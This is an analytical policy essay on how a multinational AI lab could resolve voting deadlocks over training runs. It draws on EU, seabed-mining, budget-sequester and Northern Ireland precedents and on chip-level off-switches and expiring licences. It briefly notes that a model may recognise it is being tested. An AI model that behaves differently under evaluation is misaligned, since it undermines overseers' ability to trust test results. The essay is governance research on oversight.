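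Glyphosate also provides a counterexample. In 2017 the Commission cut its proposed renewal from ten years to five, and enough states then voted in favour. A second deadlock would have left the decision to the Commission that time too, so the procedure doesn't rule out compromise. The Commission may want the political cover of a vote even when it can act without one, and a lab's managers might want the same cover for a controversial training run.

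The Commission has tried to make deadlocks rarer. Its 2017 proposal would have changed the appeal committee's voting rules, allowed a further vote by ministers and made each state's vote public, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Reform of the Comitology Regulation* (2021). A joint lab could easily publish its members' votes, or at least disclose them to members' parliaments if the subject were secret. Governments might abstain less often if they had to defend their abstentions.

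### Mining plans that pass by silence

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Its members are the parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and a 1994 agreement sets the rule for approving a "plan of work", a contractor's proposal for exploring or mining. A technical commission reviews each plan first. Under the text reproduced by the ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the Authority's Council must approve a plan the commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers, reject it. If the Council makes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

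The chambers make rejection even harder than the two-thirds threshold alone would. The Council has 36 members, and one chamber consists of four states that have invested heavily in seabed mining. If everyone votes and two of those four support a plan, the other 34 members can't reject it.

The Council's silence counts as approval only if the commission has recommended the plan. Otherwise, the Council must vote to approve it. If a joint lab copied this rule, a run recommended by a technical board could start over the objections of C, D and E, while a run without a recommendation would need two-thirds of the votes. Members would have a strong interest in who sat on the board.

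The Council has not yet approved a commercial mining plan, so there is no direct evidence of how the rule affects bargaining over one. The rule probably gives cautious states a reason to insist on strict regulations before any plan arrives, because they could hardly stop a recommended plan afterwards. In a joint lab, letting training continue by default could similarly move the hardest negotiations to the original approval of the run, because members who knew they couldn't stop it later would demand more before it started.

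### Nauru's two-year deadline

The Authority has a separate rule for mining plans submitted before it has adopted regulations. A state that sponsors a company intending to mine can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. According to Hakai Magazine, the Authority then has to either finish them or provisionally approve mining under the draft regulations.

Nauru invoked the rule in a letter dated 25 June 2021, according to *Pacific island of Nauru sets two-year deadline for UN deep-sea mining rules*. It acted for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two-year deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without any regulations in place.

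It wasn't clear what the default, which was meant to favour mining, now required. *Two-year countdown for deep seabed mining* (2022) presents the legal scholar Pradeep Singh's view that the Council could still reject an application over environmental concerns. After the deadline, Singh's *A “Deadline” Expires* (2023) urged the Council to discuss what would happen if an application arrived. The Council did not settle the question, but it reiterated in a political statement that commercial mining should not take place without regulations (IISD, *Obstacles Remain to Developing Robust, Comprehensive Deep-sea Mining Rules*).

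More than five years after Nauru's letter, the regulations are still unfinished. The deadline may have encouraged members to work faster, and since 2024 they have negotiated over a single consolidated text. But the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause. Those countries have little reason to hurry, because mining cannot easily begin without regulations. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) expects the negotiations to continue into 2027.

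Meanwhile, The Metals Company has sought permission from the United States, which is not a party to the convention. In March 2025 it announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under US law. It expected a decision by mid-December 2026, according to a Reuters report in Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and two of the company's other subsidiaries, including NORI, challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal.

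That tribunal made its first orders in July 2026, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that they did not resolve the dispute. The same month, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract because it had met the criteria for renewal, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Several states said on the record that the extension did not settle the inquiry.

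Nauru's experience suggests that a default gives members little leverage if they can't be sure what it means or whether the others will honour it. The members argued over the deadline's legal effect as well as mining, and the company that expected to benefit turned to a different government. A joint lab could have the same problem if its treaty promised that training would continue but most members refused to pay for electricity or chips after a deadlock. A government that wanted the model might then try to train it alone.

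Leaving might not end that government's obligations. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law still requires the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining, even though it never joined the convention. AI training has no equally established body of law, so a lab's founders would have to write any continuing safety duties into their treaty.

### Training only to the next limit

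A more cautious form of continuation would let a disputed run go on only until the next limit in the approved plan. The limit could be an amount of computation or a scheduled test. For the five-member lab, whose run is 60% complete, some possible limits are:

| Run may go on to | Extra training | Value of the chip time | Capability gained, in months of progress in training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
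| 70% | 10 days | $66 million | 1.0 |
| 80% | 20 days | $132 million | 2.0 |
| 90% | 30 days | $197 million | 2.8 |
| 100% | 40 days | $263 million | 3.5 |

The last column uses the same formula as before, so it is equally rough. With a limit at 70%, A and B keep the chips working for ten days, while C, D and E have some assurance that the model won't be much more capable when the members vote again. The limit also makes prior consent clearer, because nobody can claim that members who approved the plan agreed to training beyond 70%. The founders would still need a second default for a dispute that is unresolved when training reaches the limit.

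Computation is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do, particularly in reinforcement learning. A test measures abilities more directly, but members can dispute the result, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Using both would be safer, with the run stopping at 70% or when a test result falls outside the range in the approved plan, whichever happens first. The computation limit would still apply if the tests missed something.

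The members also have to meet often enough for the limits to be useful. The Seabed Authority's Council plans to meet from 8 to 19 March and from 12 to 23 July 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). If a joint lab's members kept to that calendar, a 100-day run could start after the March meeting and finish before the July one. A limit every ten days would keep the run from finishing before July, but it would then pause for months unless the members could vote between meetings.

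## The case for dissolving the lab automatically

If the default is to stop or continue a disputed run, the lab survives and its members keep arguing inside it. A dissolution default ends the lab without a vote if its members don't agree by the deadline.

A dissolution clause needs a second rule for how the chips are used before the deadline. If the five members had 90 days to agree and training continued, the run would finish within that time, and they would be dividing a complete model instead of a checkpoint.

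### What the members would have to divide

MacAskill's draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI has no dissolution clause, but its other terms give an idea of how much one would have to settle:

- **Weights, checkpoints and code.** In Forethought's draft, the lab itself owns its models and other intellectual property. If the lab stopped existing, somebody would have to inherit them.
- **Chips.** Half of the lab's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founders' countries, although those eight founders would own only 15% of the equity. If each country kept the chips on its soil, the eight would get half the hardware. If the members divided it by equity, the eight would have to give up about 70% of the chips they hosted, and they could simply refuse.
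- **Staff.** Researchers choose their own employers. Many would probably follow the chips, so a member with few chips might lose its share of the expertise too.
- **Debts.** A lab can owe years of payments for buildings, electricity and chips. If the five-member lab owed $2 billion and the members split this by votes, E would owe $200 million for a lab it could no longer use.
- **Promises not to train elsewhere.** Members of Intelsat for AGI could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only if the lab approved. After dissolution nobody could give that approval. The promise might lapse, which would free every member to race, or it might stay in force as a ban that nobody could lift.

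Founders could settle the last item in a sentence, but they might easily forget it. The limit would also have to be lower to prevent a repeat of the disputed run, since the five-member lab's whole run takes only about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

### Why weights are harder to divide than chips

If one member takes 40,000 chips, the others cannot use them, but every member can take a complete copy of the weights on a single disk.

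This also makes deletion hard to prove. Inspectors can watch engineers wipe a particular disk, but they can't show that no other copy exists. Suppose each of the five members independently has a 10% chance of secretly keeping one. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

and members who expect others to cheat have more reason to cheat themselves. A government that used its copy only for its own research might never be caught. Even honest deletion leaves something behind, because the staff remember how they built the model, and a member could train a new model on outputs it had saved.

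The best protection is to keep any member from getting a full copy of the model, for example by splitting the encrypted weights, as MacAskill suggests. The founders would have to do this from the start, because it doesn't help once a copy has leaked.

### Copies, sale, custody or deletion

There are four obvious things to do with the weights and checkpoints:

| Ending | Who can use the model afterwards | Main advantage | Main weakness |
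|---|---|---|---|
| Copies for all | Every member with enough chips | No member loses the model it paid for | Thieves have more places to steal it from |
| Sale | The buyer, and anyone who kept a copy | Members can divide money exactly | The highest bidder may not be careful |
| Custody by a third party | Nobody, until agreed conditions are met | Members can still change their minds | The custodian needs very strong security |
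| Deletion | Nobody, if everyone complies | The disputed model is gone | Members can't be sure that it is |

Members with identical copies of the model wouldn't have equal power. If each took chips in proportion to its votes, A could finish the run in 100 days, B in 200, C and D in 267, and E in 400. C, D and E wanted a halt, but five governments would have the model, and A and B would be hurrying to finish it.

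A sale has a precedent in the original Intelsat, which, as Forethought recounts, was governed by its member states until it was privatised in 2001. But weights, unlike satellites, can be copied, so buyers would pay less because they couldn't be sure the sellers hadn't kept a copy. The founders would also have to fix the terms of sale in advance, since deadlocked members might not reach the two-thirds vote that MacAskill's draft requires for passing intellectual property to a company.

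Custody keeps the most options open, but a suitable custodian is hard to find. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. A neutral foundation would therefore probably need a government to protect it, and the former members would have to trust that government. They would also need a rule for releasing the weights. If release required two-thirds of their old votes, the result would be the same as a freeze, except that the lab would no longer exist.

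Deletion suits members who think the model is dangerous. It would also destroy a checkpoint that took $395 million worth of chip time to produce, at the H100 rental price used earlier. Cautious members are the most likely to actually delete their copies, so they could end up as the only ones without the model.

### The argument that a bad result forces a settlement

The usual argument for a rule that nobody likes comes from contract law. When a contract leaves something out, courts often fill the gap with whatever most parties would have wanted. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* that it can be better to fill it with something the parties don't want. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman 2013) explains that such a "penalty default" is undesirable to at least one party, and its threat is meant to make the parties reveal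 information by writing their own term.

American courts generally won't enforce a contract for goods that doesn't state a quantity, so in effect the default quantity is zero. Neither buyer nor seller wants that, so they write down a number. This is a standard example of a penalty default, though Boardman notes that scholars have argued since the idea first appeared over which real rules, if any, qualify.

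The closest equivalent for a joint lab would be a rule that dissolves the lab at deadlock if its treaty has no deadlock clause. Founders would then have a strong reason to write one. They write an automatic dissolution clause for a different purpose, which is to make their successors settle a dispute years later. Members in deadlock disagree about what should happen, whereas a buyer and seller who forgot to state the quantity usually agree on what it should be, so the theory gives only limited support to using dissolution this way.

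Still, automatic dissolution has some appeal. Under a freeze or continuation, one side can get what it wants by refusing to compromise. Dissolution gives both sides a reason to agree before the deadline, but only if it would hurt every member state that votes, if the members expect it to happen, and if they have time to reach an agreement.

Members who can manage alone may not find dissolution bad, and this gives them bargaining power, as the two-bloc example showed. The people who vote may also suffer less from it than their countries do. A minister who expects to leave office soon might prefer dissolution to defending an unpopular compromise.

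How much members believe in the threat also matters. Suppose Go and Wait each lose 10 points from dissolution, as before, but think there is only a probability r that the lab will really dissolve. Otherwise they expect to keep postponing the deadline, and whatever is happening to the run will go on happening. If training continues in the meantime, failure costs Go 10r points on average and costs Wait 10r + 6(1 − r). Putting these into the earlier formula gives an agreed delay of

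d = 3r

months. If training is stopped in the meantime, as under the 12-month freeze, the same calculation gives d = 6 − 3r.

| Chance that the lab really dissolves | Agreed delay if training continues meanwhile | Agreed delay if training stops meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 0.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 0% | 0 months | 6 months |

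If the members don't believe the threat of dissolution at all, they bargain as they would under continuation or a freeze. Founders who rely on dissolution should therefore choose the interim rule as carefully as if it were the default.

Making dissolution more painful for every member also makes the threat less credible, because the members become more likely to all vote to postpone the deadline. This is particularly likely in a small dispute, since few governments would close a multibillion-dollar lab over a disagreement about a two-month pause.

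Time can run out even if everyone wants a deal. Governments may need their parliaments' approval, and each side may wait until the last day to see whether the other gives in. A credible threat of dissolution can also fail to produce a deal if the blocs misjudge each other, as in the earlier example of hidden information.

### The automatic cuts of the Budget Control Act

The US Congress tested such a threat on itself in the Budget Control Act, which President Obama signed on 2 August 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015), a committee with equal numbers of senators and representatives had to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If its work didn't lead to a law saving at least $1.2 trillion, automatic cuts of about $109 billion a year would begin on 2 January 2013 and last nine years. Half would come from defence and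 half from other programmes, so both parties would lose spending they cared about.

These automatic cuts are called a sequester. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) quotes a drafter of the law that first used them, who said the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

The committee's leaders announced on 21 November 2011 that they had failed to reach a compromise. Congress had more than 13 months to agree on something else before the cuts were due to begin. Shaw's *White House Budget Office* reports that in September 2012 the White House budget office warned that the cuts would be deeply destructive and were "never intended to be implemented". Congress postponed them by two months and reduced the first year's cuts to about $85 billion. They took effect on 1 March 2013. GAO's *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal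 Year 2013* (2013), from Congress's auditors, attributes them to the failure to enact the required savings.

The threat was therefore real, at least at first, but it didn't produce the deal. Perhaps each party disliked the other's terms more than the cuts. The law had also softened the penalty by exempting large programmes such as Social Security (the state pension) and capping cuts to Medicare (health insurance mainly for older people) at 2%.

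The penalty became weaker afterwards, as Congress changed the spending limits for every year from 2013 to 2021. For 2018, the automatic process had lowered the limits by $54 billion for defence and $37 billion for other programmes. Congress then raised them by $80 billion and $63 billion, more than reversing the reductions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018*. Some of these laws replaced the cuts with other savings, so the threat may have helped to produce deals, though smaller ones than the deal it was meant to force.

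Congress could carry out 78% of the first year's cuts and restore money later. Member states can't partly dissolve a joint lab, so they would face a starker choice and be even more tempted to postpone it. But the example also shows that a threat nobody wants to carry out can still do harm.

### Northern Ireland's missed deadlines

Northern Ireland's default is closer to dissolution, because the government stops working. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party each supply one of the two leaders of the power-sharing Executive, the First Minister and the deputy First Minister. If either resigns, the other loses office too, so either party can bring down the government alone.

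The Irish News' *Formation of the Northern Ireland Assembly* (2023) counts at least eight suspensions of the Assembly. In the five years from December 1999, the Executive was active for 937 days and out of action for 890. By late 2022 it had functioned on 5,057 of 8,378 days, according to FactCheckNI, so it had been out of action about 40% of the time.

The latest of these collapses also tested a deadline. The First Minister, from the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), resigned on 4 February 2022 during the party's protest against post-Brexit trade rules. Voters elected a new Assembly in May, and the parties had until 27 October to form an Executive. If they failed, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland was legally required to call another election within 12 weeks.

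They failed, but the election didn't happen. PoliticsHome's *Northern Ireland deadlock continues as election deadline delayed until spring* reports that all of Northern Ireland's parties strongly opposed one. Official notes to the *Northern Ireland (Executive Formation) Act 2024* (2024) record that the British government and Parliament moved the deadline to 8 December, then to 19 January 2023, and then to 18 January 2024. After that date passed, the minister chose 8 February, according to NI Elects' *Secretary of State extends the deadline for the formation of an Executive*. Three of the four extensions came after the old deadline had passed.

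The threat of an election was supposed to work because the parties all disliked the prospect, but their shared dislike helped to get the threat cancelled. Negotiation ended the deadlock. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland government formation* describes how the British government had £3.3 billion on offer in December 2023, and how the DUP agreed to return in late January after further talks and promises of new laws. A joint lab would probably have no outside government to pay for a settlement.

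The threat of collapse was credible, since collapses kept happening, but it didn't prevent the next one. One reason may be that the parties responsible suffered less than the public. The Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland's “government in name only” is failing to deliver* observes that dominant parties don't seem to suffer for poor results.

Walking out may have worse consequences now. In October 2026 two DUP politicians called for the party to withdraw its deputy First Minister to force out Michelle O'Neill, the First Minister from the nationalist party Sinn Féin (The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026)). The political website Slugger O'Toole's *O’Neill must go Carla?* (2026) replied that this would freeze budgets at 95%, lose Northern Ireland the extra money from that day's UK budget, and leave the DUP with the blame. A month earlier, The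 Irish Times' *Stormont staggers on, but this is a dangerous moment for Northern Ireland* (2026) had found little desire for a collapse.

Some parties in Northern Ireland want to remove the threat of collapse by walkout. Sinn Féin has proposed letting smaller parties take the place of a larger one that walks out (Emerson, 2026, *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored*). The SDLP, a smaller nationalist party, also wants the nomination to pass to the next eligible party (4ni, 2026, *SDLP Unveils Three-Phase Plan To End Stormont Stalemate*). A joint lab could similarly let a dissatisfied member leave while the others continued, so no member could close it by walking out.

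Two failures can't show how often such threats work, and failures are easier to find because few people write about threats that lead to a quiet settlement. But both cases suggest that members will change a deadline when it becomes inconvenient.

### Reasons to want the lab to end

Even if the threat of dissolution forces nobody to settle, the members may sometimes be better off without the lab. Suppose E joined a cautious research project and A now uses its votes to turn it into a military one. E could withdraw, but it would leave behind chips it had paid for and a model it had helped to build. If the lab closed at a deadline unless enough members renewed it, E's money and expertise wouldn't support the military project indefinitely.

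Concern about concentrated power leads to a similar argument. The first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, so Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours a time-limited arrangement with a binding agreement to renegotiate it, as Intelsat had. One reason is that people should be able to design better institutions after more thought and with AI's help. The paper doesn't call for automatic dissolution, but founders who want to be sure the interim arrangement won't become permanent could require the lab to close if renegotiation fails.

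Dissolution doesn't necessarily spread power, though. Forethought also prefers a project with several governments because the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. If the lab broke up and A kept the most chips and a full copy of the weights, A would have a powerful model and no partners to restrain it. A sale could give one company the same power. Deletion would avoid both outcomes, if it worked. Giving every member a copy would spread power among those with enough chips, but it would also create new rivals.

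MacAskill's interim treaty could last until five years after AGI. By then, according to Forethought, the project might be so strong that it would give up power only if it chose to. A dissolution clause meant to limit that power would have to take effect earlier, while governments could still enforce it.

### Can a treaty make dissolution final?

Under the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can amend or end it if they all agree, and they could also amend a clause that forbade amendments. Many organisations require less than unanimity for amendments. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the threshold is 85% at the International Monetary Fund, 75% at the World Trade Organization and two-thirds at the World Health Organization.

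Founders can make an extension harder by raising the voting threshold, but this gives more power to any member willing to refuse. In the five-member lab, A alone could block a postponement of dissolution that needed two-thirds or 75% of the votes. At 85%, B alone could too. If postponement had to be unanimous, E could end the lab with a tenth of the votes, and might demand a great deal to keep it open.

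Reviving the lab after it closes is just as hard to prevent. The same five governments could sign a new treaty the next day and reconnect their chips. Rehiring staff who had taken other jobs would be harder, so the threat of dissolution would still put some pressure on the governments to agree, even if everyone expected a revival.

Only an irreversible step would rule out a simple restart. Suppose the lab kept its weights and checkpoints only in encrypted form, and a custodian had orders to destroy the key at the deadline unless it received a signed agreement. The members could still build a new lab, but they would have to train the model again. They would probably believe this threat, provided they couldn't withdraw the orders. But they would lose the model even if they settled slightly late, as Northern Ireland's parties did when they reached agreement less than two weeks after the deadline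 of 18 January 2024.

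## Defaults that differ by decision or change with time

No single default suits every dispute, so founders might give each kind of decision its own default, or let one default replace another after a set time.

### Sorting decisions by what the lab can undo

The five-member lab could choose its defaults partly by how much the members could still reverse later:

| Decision | What happens in a deadlock | Reason |
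|---|---|---|
| Finishing the current run | Stops for 60 days of tests, then continues in short steps | Members can delete the model, but a stored run loses value |
| Starting a larger run | Doesn't start | No half-finished work is at risk |
| Using a new model internally | Tests only | Programmers could use the model to build its successor |
| Deploying a new model publicly | Waits 60 days, then a small trial on the lab's own servers | The lab can end a trial but can't undo what the model did |
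| Releasing weights | Never happens without a vote | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Keeping a model in use | Stays at its present level, with emergency restrictions | Users depend on it |

This combination is only an illustration, and none of the proposals for joint labs includes anything like it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which is about how governments should regulate companies, draws a similar line between new and existing models. Under one of its options, an agency could stop a developer that broke certain testing rules from deploying further models until it fixed the fault. The agency could also restrict models already in use, but only in extreme cases.

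EU law varies its default by subject. A first deadlock blocks drafts on health and safety, as in the glyphosate case, but not most others. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the Working of Committees During 2013* gives this rule as a main reason disputes went to the appeal committee. Of the 23 drafts the Commission had referred to that committee, 21 concerned health and consumer protection. Individual laws can be stricter. *Article 30 Committee procedure* (2015), a clause in one such law, forbids the Commission to adopt a draft when the committee gives no opinion.

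The United States has a mixed default for its own government. If Congress doesn't agree on funding, the Antideficiency Act generally stops the affected agencies from spending. But some activities are "exempt" because they still have funding, and others are "excepted" because the law lets them continue without it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The main exception, according to Lawfare, covers emergencies that threaten human life or property. Staff covered by it must work without pay until the shutdown ends.

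This arrangement protects essential services, but it hasn't forced quick agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Gaps* records a government-wide gap of 42 full days starting in October 2025 and a 75-day gap at the Department of Homeland Security ending in April 2026. One reason may be that the services voters would miss most keep running. A mixed default in a joint lab could likewise make a long deadlock easier to bear.

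The lab also needs a default use for its chips when a run is stopped. The American think tank IFP proposes that when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, policy should encourage developers to move resources to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. A deadlock clause could make this transfer automatic. If the chips instead sat idle for 60 days, it would cost the five-member lab about $395 million at the H100 rental price used earlier.

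### A freeze that ends by itself

A default that changes with time also changes the bargaining. Take the two blocs again, and suppose that the run stops for two months and then goes ahead if they still disagree. Failure costs Go 2 points and costs Wait 4, because the delay is four months shorter than Wait would like. The earlier formula gives

d = 3 + (2 − 4)/2 = 2 months

This is the only delay both blocs would accept, since Go would refuse a longer one and Wait would refuse a shorter one, so the right to make the only offer gives no advantage. Founders can produce any agreed delay from zero to six months by setting the length of the freeze, but they have to choose that length years before anyone has seen the model.

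Suppose instead that dissolution follows the two-month freeze. If the freeze adds 2 points to the 10 that Go loses from dissolution and nothing to Wait's loss, the formula gives a four-month delay. The right to make the only offer matters a great deal here, because Go could get no delay if it made the offer, and Wait could get six months if it did.

In a long dispute, the last stage of the default matters most. If the freeze were followed by ten days of training and then a second, indefinite freeze, patient members would bargain almost as if the rule had been an indefinite freeze from the start.

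*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a much slower sequence for a treaty that caps training computation. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or to terminate it. Finke doesn't say what happens if they can't agree on that choice. Presumably the cap would lapse with the treaty after five years, so a deadlock would favour development.

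### Rules that expire on the chip

People have to carry out all of these defaults, and a government that dislikes the result might not cooperate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would apply the rules themselves. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which would check the chip's work and block anything the current rules forbid. States would change the rules by signing an update with secret cryptographic keys.

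The design is meant for an agreement covering chips in many countries, but a joint lab could adopt the same rules for disagreements. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each update. This makes the rules hard to abuse, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can become.

The alternative is to accept an update with k of n votes. A state then needs more than n − k votes to be sure of blocking a change. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on having that many, because the others could otherwise agree on rules that slow down the chips or models it mainly uses.

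Each set of rules would expire, for example after three months, and a chip without new rules would lock down. This is meant to make every user install the latest version. But if the approvers deadlocked over the next version, every chip would stop, including those running models in hospitals. That would be a far broader freeze than stopping a single training run. An approver could demand large concessions for its signature, and one that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

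Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing rules, and the effect depends on how many are required. Suppose each member of the five-member lab holds one key. The current rules allow the disputed run, C, D and E want stricter ones, and no update gets all five signatures. If an extension needs only one signature, A can keep the old rules in force indefinitely and the run continues. If it needs three, C, D and E can withhold their signatures, and every chip locks when the rules expire.

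A low number creates another problem. An approver could sign a stricter update in public and secretly extend the old rules for its own hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, all imperfect:

- **Require more signatures.** This makes secret extensions harder, but gives a smaller group the power to hold up the whole system.
- **Have chips prove which version they are running.** A state could still claim that some chips had gone missing on the way to a data centre.
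- **Keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs.** The device could then refuse to sign two conflicting versions, but the details need more research.

### Vetoes, basic rights and ratchets

Founders could also leave out the extension on purpose, so that any approver could stop the chips by withholding its signature. Frontier development would then need the continuing consent of every major state, which some people may think right for a technology that could endanger everyone. Aarne and Petrie consider this most feasible if it applies only to chips used for research, while chips that run existing models follow separate rules. A deadlock would then freeze research, but users such as hospitals could keep running their existing models. The arrangement fails if users can do research on the chips meant for deployment.

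Those separate rules could be a *baseline*, a restrictive set that a chip returns to when its current rules expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. It might always permit small groups of chips to do any computation, and larger groups to run models that the approvers had declared safe. If the baseline permitted most uses other than research, a deadlock would do much less damage and the approvers might not need extensions.

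The baseline's weakness is its permanence. Users couldn't be certain of their rights if the approvers could change them, but a permanent baseline also means that nobody could force users to fix a loophole. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, warns against approving models irrevocably, because their full danger may become clear only long after deployment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the right level is hard to choose, because a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a very strict one is almost the same as none.

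Approvers might also adopt rules that limit future rules, such as a ban on updates that single out one state. With that protection, states might accept majority voting and deadlock less often. But a chip can only apply a rule that engineers have expressed in technical terms, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for an idea like fairness between states.

A simpler option is a *ratchet*, which allows the rules to become more permissive but never stricter. After a major accident, for example, states might ban all large computations and then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. A deadlock would leave the remaining bans in place, and so act as a freeze on everything the approvers hadn't yet permitted. However, they couldn't add a restriction when a new danger appeared, and the ban, like any fixed limit on computation, would weaken as training methods improved.

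The series also describes how hardware could enforce a default of continuing only until the next test. Chips could require tests at regular intervals during training and block further work if a test was missing or its result crossed a limit. *Technical Options* suggests different voting thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a set range. A joint lab could use the smaller majority to move its next test from 70% of a run to 65%.

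### How close the hardware is

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design for the expiry mechanism. Engineers would build thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit stops part of the chip from working. The design relies on expiry because an owner could easily block a signal telling the chip to stop. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

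Nobody has built the whole system. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates off-switches as needing more research and calls shared control of training runs "speculative", with no prototype. One open question is what the system should do when a signatory doesn't respond, which is very close to asking what the default should be. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering of computation, another part of the system, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely.

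Today's controls are much simpler. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes an American bill that would require location checks more generally. Neither measure controls what a chip computes. A joint lab that owned its chips could copy much of Aarne and Petrie's design without new hardware by making its approvals expire and giving inspectors access to the machines.

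### Would states keep to the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine whether states would cheat. Two blocs have an agreement on AI, and each can cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other finds out, both start racing. The model has four parameters:

- **U(C)**, the value of continued cooperation, which they set to 1.
- **U(W)**, the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
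- **P(doom)**, the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both blocs.
- **P(W | D)**, the chance that the first bloc to defect wins the race.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie set the value of victory, U(W), at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. They chose 10% partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. With these values, cooperation is stable as long as the first bloc to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. Detecting the defection quickly would keep that chance well below 74%. If a bloc valued victory at 2, the limit would fall to 56%.

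They also state that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning. That doesn't follow from their own condition. A bloc that was certain to win would expect U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is below 1 only if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, when U(W) is 1.5, and 75%, not 25%, when U(W) is 4. The printed version therefore makes agreements look far too stable when states badly want to win.

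The model has other limits, several of which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. States would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, which makes racing more tempting than the model implies. Real cheating also comes in degrees, from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie also think rules enforced by chips may be less stable than an agreement in which the chips only verify what each state is doing, because a state that unlocked its own chips would have a large advantage over states whose chips were still locked.

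The model covers cheating but not deadlock, though a bad default would affect its result. If a long freeze reduced the value of cooperation for one bloc from 1 to 0.8 and the other values stayed the same, that bloc would defect when its chance of winning was above 59%, instead of 74%. Members who expect to lose every deadlock therefore have more reason to prepare to leave.

### Three designs and three disputes

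Some invented disputes make it easier to compare mixed and simple defaults. In each one, A and B want to go ahead, C, D and E don't, and neither side reaches two-thirds. The lab could use one of three designs:

- **Freeze only.** The disputed activity stops until two-thirds of the votes favour resuming it.
- **Continuation to the next test.** The activity goes on until the next scheduled test, then stops until two-thirds favour resuming it. Tests take place after every tenth of a training run, and every 30 days for a model in use.
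- **Staged.** The lab follows the table at the start of this section. After the 60-day freeze, training continues in ten-day steps with five days of tests between them. It goes on only while the results stay within a range that the members approved before the run.

In the third dispute, users have found a way to make a deployed model help with hacking. Under the staged design, a safety officer can switch off the affected feature for 14 days, and an independent panel can extend the order.

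| Dispute | Freeze only | Continuation to the next test | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at 60% | Stops at once | Stops at 70%, after ten days | Stops for 60 days, then finishes on day 115 if results are acceptable |
| Finished model awaiting release | Stays unreleased | Stays unreleased | Stays unreleased for 60 days, then a small trial if results are acceptable |
| Deployed model with a new flaw | Stops for all users at once | Stays in full use for up to 30 days, then stops | Loses the affected feature at once; other uses continue |

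For the half-finished run, continuing to the next test mostly postpones the freeze, though the extra ten days make the checkpoint more durable. If training methods improve at the rate used earlier, a run stored at 70% keeps some value for eight months instead of six. The staged design gives C, D and E time for tests and A and B a way to finish. But it leaves the chips idle for 75 days, which costs about $493 million, and it shrinks the lab's lead from four months to about one and a half if the rival keeps its pace. A lab with a one-month lead would probably need a much shorter first stage.

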